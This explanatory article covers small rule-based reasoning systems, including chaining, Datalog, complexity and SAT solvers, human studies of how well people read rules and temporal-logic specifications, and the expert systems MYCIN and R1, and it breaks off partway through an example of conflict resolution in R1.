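# Small Rule-Based Reasoning Systems: Interpretability, Formal Verification and the Cost of Expressive Power

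## What is a small rule-based reasoning system?

A rule-based reasoning system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying explicit if-then rules to facts. In the 1970s and 1980s, such programs were the core of expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Insurers, banks and benefits agencies still use systems descended from them, partly because people who are not programmers can read and change the rules. *Knowledge, Logic, and Constraints* (2026) gives the example of an actuary editing a rule that adds a surcharge to life insurance for smokers over 65. Rule-based systems are also attractive because a rule can have an exact meaning, so it should be possible to prove what a set of rules will and will not do, at least while the set is small.

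### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A fact is a statement that the system takes as given, such as "this applicant is a student". A rule is a statement that a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. It contains no knowledge of the subject, so the same engine can run rules about welfare benefits or network faults.

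Take a toy benefits office with three rules:

- Low-income rule: if a person is a student, that person has a low income.
- Eligibility rule: if a person is a resident and has a low income, that person is eligible.
- Supplement rule: if a person is eligible and has a child, that person gets a supplement.

One applicant comes with three facts: student, resident, has a child.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and adds whatever follows from them. The engine finds "student", applies the low-income rule and adds "low income". That was the condition the eligibility rule lacked, so the engine can now apply it and add "eligible". The supplement rule then adds "supplement". A further pass adds nothing, so the engine stops with six facts, three given and three derived. The order in which it tries the rules does not affect the result, because these rules only add facts.

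Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether this applicant gets the supplement. Only the supplement rule has that conclusion, so the engine must establish its two conditions, "eligible" and "has a child". "Has a child" is a fact. To establish "eligible", the engine uses the eligibility rule, which requires "resident", also a fact, and "low income". The low-income rule requires "student", which is a fact too, so the answer is yes. If the question were only whether the applicant has a low income, the engine would use just the low-income rule. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, uses backward chaining, while forward chaining is common in production systems, according to *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining* (2014).

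Without the fact "student", neither method can derive "low income", so neither can derive "eligible". This shows only that eligibility does not follow from the system's facts and rules, not that the person is ineligible. Many systems treat whatever they cannot derive as false. A benefits office that does the same will turn away an unemployed resident with a low income if nobody entered that fact and no rule derives it.

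### The main forms of rule

The benefits rules are Horn rules because each has only positive conditions and one positive conclusion. Logicians also write a Horn rule as a list of alternatives joined by "or", at most one of which is positive. The eligibility rule becomes "not resident, or not low income, or eligible", which is false only for a resident with a low income who is not eligible. A Horn rule can also have no conclusion and just forbid a combination, as in "nobody is both a student and a pensioner". "Every resident is a student or employed" is not a Horn rule because it has two positive conclusions. An engine cannot just add one of them to its facts.

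Datalog is a language of Horn rules with variables, so that one rule covers everybody. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) introduces it with the example of ancestors, which takes two rules:

- X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
- X is an ancestor of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z.

The longer rule uses the relation it helps to define, so it can reach back any number of generations. *DatalogBench* (2026) defines the output of a Datalog program as the least fixed point, the smallest set of facts that contains the input and to which the rules add nothing more. Datalog has no function symbols, so a rule cannot build a new object out of an old one. The engine can only recombine names that already occur in the rules or the data. The set of facts it could derive is therefore finite, as the definitions in *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog*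 (2026) make explicit.

*Programming in logic without logic programming* (2016) contrasts logic programs with production rules, which have the form "if conditions then actions" and whose actions overwrite the current state. If one production rule sets the monthly payment to 100 for a student and another sets it to 150 for a parent, the payment for a student with a child depends on which rule fires last. The engine therefore needs a policy for choosing between rules, and *An Approach to the Implementation of Overlapping Rules in Standard ML* lists priorities, probabilities and the closeness of the match among the options. A reader has to know this policy as well as the rules to predict what a production system will do.

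Decision lists, decision sets and decision trees assign one outcome to each input, with no chain of intermediate conclusions. Programs often learn them from data. The definitions here follow *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the same policy in each form, which grants the benefit to residents who are students or have a child.

| Form | The policy in that form |
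|---|---|
| Decision list (the first rule that applies decides) | If not resident, refuse. Otherwise, if student, grant. Otherwise, if has a child, grant. Otherwise refuse. |
| Decision set (no order, with a default) | Grant if resident and student. Grant if resident and has a child. By default, refuse. |
| Decision tree (branching tests) | Resident? If no, refuse. If yes: student? If yes, grant. If no: has a child? If yes, grant; if no, refuse. |

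Each rule in the decision set is true by itself, but the line "if student, grant" in the decision list is not, because a student who lives abroad is refused under the line above it.

### What "small" can mean

The number of rules in a system is a poor guide to how much reasoning it involves, although people may call a system small because it has few rules. The benefits office has three rules, while the bank's loan-approval system at the start of *Knowledge, Logic, and Constraints* has 12,000. But given 1,000 people, the two ancestor rules have a million possible conclusions, one for every ordered pair of people.

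A system can also be small because its rule language is weak, leaving out features that would make reasoning harder. Datalog is small in this sense however many rules a program has, and forward chaining over it always ends. *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024) describes an extension that lets facts contain other facts, but this removes the guarantee of a finite result. Even a single rule can make forward chaining run forever. Starting from 0, the rule "if n is a number, then n + 1 is a number" never stops producing new facts.

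A system may also be small in the sense that its number of possible states is bounded. The benefits office takes three yes-or-no inputs, which give eight possible cases, so a clerk could check the whole system by writing them out. Thirty such inputs would give more than a billion cases, which is still a bounded number but too many to check by hand.

These properties don't always occur together. The rule about numbers is as short as a rule set can be, yet it has unlimited states, while a Datalog program with ten thousand rules over a fixed stock of names has finitely many. The claim that small systems are easy to verify can therefore be true if "small" means having few states but false if it means having few rules.

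### What "transparent" can mean

Transparency also comes in several kinds. Reading the rules is the least demanding, since anyone can understand the eligibility rule. Predicting the output of the whole set is harder because it depends on how the rules combine. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critical essay on the word "interpretable" in machine learning, uses "simulatability" for a person's ability to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. According to the essay, no type of model has this property automatically, and an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Transparency also depends on whether the person has to understand the whole model or only follow one case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 outcomes takes only ten tests for any single input, so a person can trace one applicant through it even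 though nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

Explaining a single decision, such as why an applicant was refused, is another separate task. One possible explanation is the chain of rules that fired. Another is an abductive explanation, a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take.

If we replace "student" with "p17" and "low income" with "q4" throughout the rules, the engine derives the same conclusions, but a reader can no longer tell what the rules are about. According to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, much of the apparent clarity of a logical or causal model comes from labels such as "rain" and "sprinkler", which the mathematics does not depend on. One commenter on the essay agreed but found the title too strong, since five unlabelled parameters are obviously easier to understand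 than five thousand. That seems right for small systems, though even with three rules, somebody has to decide whether an apprentice counts as a student.

### Verification, validation and the length of a description

Verification means proving that a system meets a stated specification, such as "only residents get the supplement". If nobody can enter "eligible" or "supplement" directly as facts, "supplement" can come only from the supplement rule, which requires "eligible", and "eligible" can come only from the eligibility rule, which requires "resident". The specification then holds for every possible applicant.

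Validation means checking that the specification or the rules express what people want, which no proof can establish. The low-income rule assigns a low income to every student, including one who lives on a large inheritance. If the legislature meant to help the poor, the rule is wrong even though the system will apply it correctly.

People also confuse two kinds of strength in a rule language, expressive power and succinctness. Expressive power is what the language can state or compute. Horn rules, for example, cannot state that every resident is a student or employed, however long the description. Succinctness is how briefly the language can state the things it can express. Decision sets, lists and trees over yes-or-no features have equal expressive power because each can represent every yes-or-no policy, but one may need a far longer description than another for the same policy.

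Suppose an office recognises ten pairs of documents and grants a benefit to anyone who holds both documents of at least one pair. A decision set needs ten rules with two conditions each to express this policy, while a decision tree needs at least 1,024 branches. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to hold exactly one document from every pair, and the office must refuse every applicant who does. A branch that refuses such an applicant must test the missing document in each pair, because only that test shows the pair is incomplete. Another such applicant who lacks different documents will hold at least one of those tested, and so must end on a different branch.

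### A scale of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case time or memory they require grows with input length. For an input of length $n = 100$, an algorithm with polynomial growth of $n^2$ takes a manageable 10,000 steps, while one with exponential growth of $2^n$ would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Most of the examples in the table come from *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

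| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Can a given set of Horn rules without variables all be true together? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does any assignment of true and false satisfy a given formula? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | Is a given formula true under every assignment? (One failing assignment disproves it.) |
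| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. Can the first player force it to come out true? |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves it in exponential time | Can White force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm is correct and finishes on every input | Will a given program ever stop? |

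P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME. Whether P is smaller than NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said he was 96 per cent confident that it is. Theorists call the hardest problems in a class "complete" for it, and a polynomial algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP.

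A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. It picks a value for one variable and works out which other values this forces. When it hits a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the same conflict, then backs up and tries again. To verify that only residents get the supplement, an engineer gives the solver the three benefits rules, adds that "supplement" and "eligible" hold only when a rule yields them, and then asserts "supplement" and "not resident", the opposite of the specification. "Supplement" forces "eligible", which forces "resident", and this contradiction proves that no nonresident can get the supplement. Although the problem is hard in the worst case, solvers routinely settle problems with millions of variables in seconds, according to *Knowledge,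 Logic, and Constraints*.

In October 2026, SAT's worst case turned out to be less bad than theorists had supposed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026, explains it for general readers). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm for formulas whose clauses have three literals each. The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$, though the time may still exceed every polynomial.

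OpenAI announced its own refutation of ETH in the same week. It will make no difference to engineers, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. OpenAI had reported a computer-verified proof, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement behind it was the intended one, though for a somewhat weaker bound.

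An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to numbers, strings and other data, which is necessary for rules about money and dates. For example, one rule might grant a benefit for incomes below 12,000 and another refuse it for incomes above 12,000. An engineer can use an SMT solver to find an income that neither rule covers, and it will return 12,000.

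## Can people predict and check what a set of rules will do?

An SMT solver can find an income that two rules fail to cover, but the clerks who apply the rules and the officials who approve them usually just read them. A clerk has to work out what the rules imply for one applicant, while an official has to judge whether they could treat any possible applicant wrongly. In experiments, people who take their time can mostly do the clerk's kind of task when the rules are short. They do much worse at the official's kind, and training in logic helps only a little.

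### Working out one answer

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a decision set make it hard to use. They wrote decision sets by hand for two imaginary computer systems, one recommending meals to aliens and the other medicines, so that nobody could answer from experience. Each question showed the rules, three observations about an alien, and a dictionary listing, for example, which foods are grains. Participants answered three kinds of question:

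- Prediction: choose a recommendation that fits the rules.
- Checking: say whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- What-if: say whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one observation changed.

The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who got a full set of three practice questions right. Some participants saw decision sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. Others saw sets with 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. The researchers either named each combination or wrote it out in full every time. A third group saw conditions that appeared between two and five times. The table gives the estimated extra time per correct answer.

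| Change to the decision set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. A named concept is an intermediate conclusion, like "low income" in the benefits rules, that the reader has to establish before using it. Programmers normally name a recurring condition to keep the text short, but these readers were faster when the condition was written out in longer lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that a reader can evaluate a long line on its own, whereas a named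 concept needs one line to define it and another to use it.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits, which suggests that a clerk with a long queue would make mistakes that a patient reader would avoid. The practice questions also screened out people who could not follow the rules and many who were rushing to get paid, so the general public might do worse.

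The type of question did affect accuracy. What-if questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were 76 per cent lower for what-if questions than for predictions in the medicine setting, and 82 per cent lower in the meal setting. That is a large drop, given that a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Accuracy fell even though a what-if question involves only two cases, the alien as it is and the alien with one observation changed, rather than all the cases.

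### A convincing rule is not always a clear one

People may like a rule for reasons unrelated to how well they can apply it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, therefore distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

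A learning program run on mushroom data found that a foul odour identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms without misclassifying any edible ones. With another setting, the program produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. This rule identifies 2,192 poisonous mushrooms, again without misclassifying any edible ones. The odour rule is quicker to apply, but the longer one may be more convincing because it describes the mushroom more fully.

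To test whether people prefer short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and the workers marked on a five-point scale which one was more plausible. The 1,002 judgements leaned towards the longer rules for mushrooms and cities, where the correlation between length and preference (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.37 and 0.20 respectively. The correlation was close to zero for traffic accidents and films.

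Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so an extra condition that narrows a rule can seem to widen it. The researchers repeated the experiment with an entry quiz that included rules whose conditions could not all be true together. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. The failure rates are also worrying, because a rule that can never apply is one of the simplest faults a reader could look for.

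When judging the film rules, participants also favoured those with higher percentages of correct predictions and ignored how many films each rule covered. In one pair, the first rule covered 995 films and was right about 52 per cent of them, while the second covered 55 and was right about 53 per cent. The larger sample is much better evidence.

Knowledge of the subject may also affect whether people find larger or smaller models easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found the larger models more understandable when the subject was work, which they knew about, but preferred the smaller ones when the subject was contact lenses.

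These preferences are consistent with the finding that longer decision sets take more time to use, because participants in the plausibility experiments did not have to apply the rules. A longer rule can be both slower to use and easier to believe. An office that wants to know which rules its staff can use would have to give them test cases, because asking which rules seem clearest only shows which ones they accept.

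### Judging everything that a specification allows

The official's task has been studied mostly with robots. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating how measured quantities, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, must behave over time. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. In STL, an engineer could write:

$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to nearest opponent} > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to goal} < 1)$$

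$G$ ("globally") means "at every step in this interval", and $F$ ("finally") means "at some step in this interval". The robot must therefore stay more than one square from every opponent at every step from 0 to 30, and must be at the goal at some step in that interval.

A decision set gives one outcome for each input, whereas this formula permits many paths. If the engineer wrote $F$ instead of $G$ in the first half, the robot would have to be clear of its opponents only once and could then run into them. Most of the paths a person might sketch would still look fine, but to approve the formula, a reader has to be sure that every path it permits is acceptable.

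Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether specifications guaranteed that a robot would win a game of capture the flag. Some participants came from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops mathematical specifications and proofs for computer systems. In the game, played on a grid, a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants learned the notation, practised with feedback and then judged 30 specifications each. They could answer that a specification guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

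Participants were right 45% ± 20% of the time (mean and standard deviation). The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation for their errors. The specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and length had no significant effect within that range.

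The typical participant scored 45 per cent, which is better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three possible answers. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have done better still, scoring about 50 per cent on average. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak, at 0.28.

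The participants were biased towards answering "valid". They were right more often than not when a specification guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. This bias is dangerous in an official who approves rules, because the rules wrongly accepted are the ones that permit harm.

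Even among the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods, confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. To try to ensure that these participants were experts, the researchers had lowered the self-ratings of people who, for instance, mistook everyday arithmetic for formal logic. They also point out that experts spend most of their time on other tasks, such as designing systems that learn specifications, and may have little practice in checking specifications by hand.

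Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as understandable to people. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone other than their own authors.

### Does practice with examples help?

If people accept a specification after finding one good path, making them look for more might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 adults and a simpler game, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. People in two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification. A control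 group only gave answers.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but not by much. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, 65% would mean that they knew three answers in ten. Accuracy was only 45% in the earlier experiment, but that experiment had three possible answers and a different game, so the difference does not show that people improved.

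This time, people were not significantly better at judging valid specifications than invalid ones, so the bias towards acceptance is less certain than the low accuracy, which appeared in both experiments. The results leave out eight people who gave up, and the training lasted only one session, so a longer course might still help. Without prompting, one participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is the right way to look for a bad path. Hurley and colleagues propose testing whether people who look for loopholes at work, such as lawyers and compliance officers, do better than experts in logic.

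### Misreading "always" and "until"

Readers sometimes misunderstand the formula itself, before they consider any paths. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such errors in linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL that describes a sequence of states without measured quantities or time intervals. Besides "always" and "eventually", LTL has operators for "in the next state" and "until". The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed.

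The researchers first let 90 students write questions for one another, to find out which formulas caused trouble. They then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table gives the share of wrong answers in the two translation tasks.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
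| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing LTL formulas was much harder than reading them, and even researchers got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. A common mistake was to leave out "always". Suppose an office wants the rule "if a claimant reports a job, the payment stops in the next month". Without "always" in front, the LTL formula for this rule applies only to the first month. A claimant who reports a job in the fifth month could keep the payment without violating the formula.

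"Until" caused a different mistake. In LTL, "the light is red until it is green" requires the light to turn green eventually. About half of the 57 students gave at least one answer suggesting that it could stay red forever. Everyday English allows that reading, which may explain why translating formulas into words did not help the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. The word "after" also confused students when one version of the language used it for the next state, so the researchers changed it to "next_state".

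*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor that is built around these misconceptions and adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes.

### Is it harder to judge all behaviour than one case?

The LTL project also included a task closer to the clerk's, in which participants saw a formula and one sequence of states and had to say whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Of 728 answers, 82 (about 11 per cent) showed one of the misconceptions. By comparison, 35 per cent of answers were wrong when people judged every path that an STL specification allowed, a task that also offered two possible answers. The comparison is rough because the people in the LTL project had studied the logic and saw short formulas, while most of the people judging whole specifications were new to STL and saw formulas of 43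 to 97 symbols.

Hurley and colleagues provide better evidence, because the same people drew paths and judged whole specifications. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification, so some people could not reliably follow the formula even for one path of their own. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than were people who rightly rejected it. Those who did had found winning paths but missed the losing ones. Some of the people who rightly rejected it had based their answer on a path that the specification did not allow.

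The difference is also to be expected because there are far too many possible cases to check one by one. If a robot can stay put or move in four directions, 30 steps give $5^{30}$ possible sequences of moves, or nearly a billion trillion. A person can check one sequence by following its 30 steps, but checking all of them requires either an argument that covers every case or a clever search for an exception, which a few successful examples don't provide.

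Ordinary if-then rules may be easier to judge than temporal ones. They have no "until" to misread, and a careful official could write out all eight cases of the benefits office, so the robot experiments do not show that people cannot check a rule set of that size. The same problem returns as the number of inputs grows, however, because the official then has to reason about cases in groups. Participants in the alien meal experiments answered questions about one or two cases at a time, so their high accuracy does not show how well people would judge a whole decision set. The 45 and 65 per cent figures apply to temporal specifications, but people could also mistakenly accept other rules after seeing a few good examples if there are too many cases to list.

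### Tools that change the reader's task

People are better at judging single cases, so some newer tools require only that. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that learns an LTL formula from a teacher, who labels individual sequences as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, without ever having to read the formula. The approach still needs to be tested with human users, who will sometimes label a sequence wrongly.

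Other tools let people search for behaviour they are worried about. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to ask when a simulated car behaved in a certain way, and the program turned their choices into temporal logic. Most chose suitable queries and understood the results. Those who failed often confused "behind" with "in front of", or looked only at how a sequence started and ended and ignored the constraint on what happened in between, which a few snapshots cannot show.

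Language models can now write formal specifications from ordinary text, which makes checking those specifications more important. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes adding a short explanation of each part of a formula and drawing the formula as a timeline, so that people who don't know the logic can compare it with the original request. Experiments are needed to test whether such aids improve judgement, since the English versions and decision trees in the capture-the-flag game made no difference.

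*SpecSyn* (2026) presents a system that writes program specifications with a language model. It reports that 17 graduate students rated the system's specifications about as highly as the reference specifications, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it should do. But these ratings don't show whether people can predict what a specification allows, since a specification, like the mushroom rules, can seem convincing to people who can't.

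Performance tests are more informative, but the recent ones are small. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students using an AI tool completed 18 of 21 tasks (85.7 per cent). They were writing specifications and proof hints in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Unlike most officials who approve benefits rules, the students had tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so they did not have to judge its correctness themselves.

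People still seem to be useful for finding mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concludes that people should identify the errors in specifications written by a language model and leave the repairs to the model. Machine proof does not replace people, because someone still has to read a specification to validate it. For *AuXSpec* (2026), researchers reviewed 300 reference problems used to test programs that write specifications, and confirmed errors in 22 of them. The error rate was higher for easy problems (9.7 per cent) than for hard ones (5.5 per cent). In 14 problems the specification itself was faulty, and human review and machine proof both caught the fault in only three of these.

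## What happened to transparency when rule bases grew?

The decision sets in the alien meal experiments had at most ten lines. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had hundreds or thousands of rules, and their builders kept changing them for years. Two of the best documented are MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and R1, which configured computers. In both, people could still read any single rule, but they had trouble working out why the rules were arranged as they were or what changing one would do.

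### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. The program recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. Rule numbers in the published examples run to 578, so the full set probably had several hundred rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces Rule 543, which has four conditions:

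- The infection is meningitis.
- The only evidence is circumstantial, with no direct laboratory observation of the organism.
- The meningitis is bacterial.
- The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, MYCIN counts this as evidence for several bacteria, with a weight of 0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella*.

MYCIN used backward chaining, so it asked the doctor a question only when some rule needed the answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argued that experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions, and MYCIN therefore let the doctor reply to a question with "why". In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed "why" three times, and each time MYCIN displayed the next rule in the chain:

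1. A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed (Rule 343).
2. A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids (Rule 395).
3. Corticosteroids are evidence for certain bacteria (Rule 543).

The doctor then answered no. After the consultation, a "how" question made MYCIN trace the same chain in the other direction. To show how it had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it listed Rule 395 and the question that had supplied the missing fact. These answers described the program's reasoning accurately because MYCIN built them from the rules it had used.

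MYCIN also gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a program.

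| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
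| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the faculty. The results do suggest that it was about as good, at least on this task. But the evaluators saw only prescriptions, so their ratings don't show whether anyone could learn medicine from the rules.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

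Clancey tried to find out by building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. It turned out that the rules left out much of what a student needed. Rule 535 shows the problem. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The conclusion is that the cause may be pneumococcus or *E. coli*. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it did in MYCIN, because the program checked them from the top and asked questions as it went. For a six-year-old, the program would stop at the fourth condition. Swapping the last two conditions would leave the rule's conclusions unchanged, but the doctor would have to say whether the six-year-old was an alcoholic.

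The age condition therefore serves to prevent a silly question. It reflects an assumption about who drinks and has nothing to do with how the bacteria behave, yet it looks just like the condition about alcoholism. A student could easily conclude that these bacteria attack adults and children differently. The first three conditions make MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial, a sensible strategy of moving from general diagnoses to specific ones. Only the fifth condition, alcoholism, is medical evidence for the conclusion, and the rule omits the reason it matters. Alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria to the lungs, and their defences are weaker.

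The order of the rules could mislead a student in the opposite way. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. It asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because someone had entered Rule 535 first. A student who watched the consultation might look for a medical reason that didn't exist. The "why" command couldn't explain either kind of order, since it could only display the rule that required the answer.

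Even a rule with a single condition could be hard to understand. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain this explanation. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling over this rule as early as 1975. Writing down the missing reasons would not have been simple, because physicians often could not explain why their rules were correct. By 1993, Clancey regarded such explanations as rationales composed after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right.

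Some of the labels also became less clear as the rule base developed. Rule authors used "significance" to mean both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. The program still gave good advice, because that required only some link between the data and the conclusion. The certainty weights were ambiguous too. They combined the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed to a weight of 0.4.

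### R1 and the problem of choosing between rules

R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation came to call XCON, checked customers' orders for VAX computers. A typical system had about 90 components, and R1 added any that were missing and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. McDermott describes in *The Formative Years* how the program grew from a prototype of about 250 rules in April 1979 to about 750 that September.

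Digital tested this version by having six experts examine its output for 50 orders. The first order took them eight hours, the second took two, and the others took about one each. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that R1 was ready for regular use. But 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Wrong or missing rules accounted for roughly two fifths of the problems. The rest came from errors in the component database, input errors and misunderstandings by the staff.

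R1 was a production system. On each cycle, its engine compared every rule with working memory, the store of current facts, and fired one that matched. When several rules matched, the engine needed a policy for choosing between them, called conflict resolution. R1 relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched, and others as well, the engine fired the more specific rule, on the assumption that it was meant for that situation.

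Three invented rules show what this does to a reader:

- Spare rule: if a module is unplaced, pack it as a loose spare.
- Slot rule: if a module is unplaced and a slot is free, put the module in the slot.
- Panel rule: if a module is unplaced, a slot is free and a panel is free, put the module in the slot and connect it to the panel.

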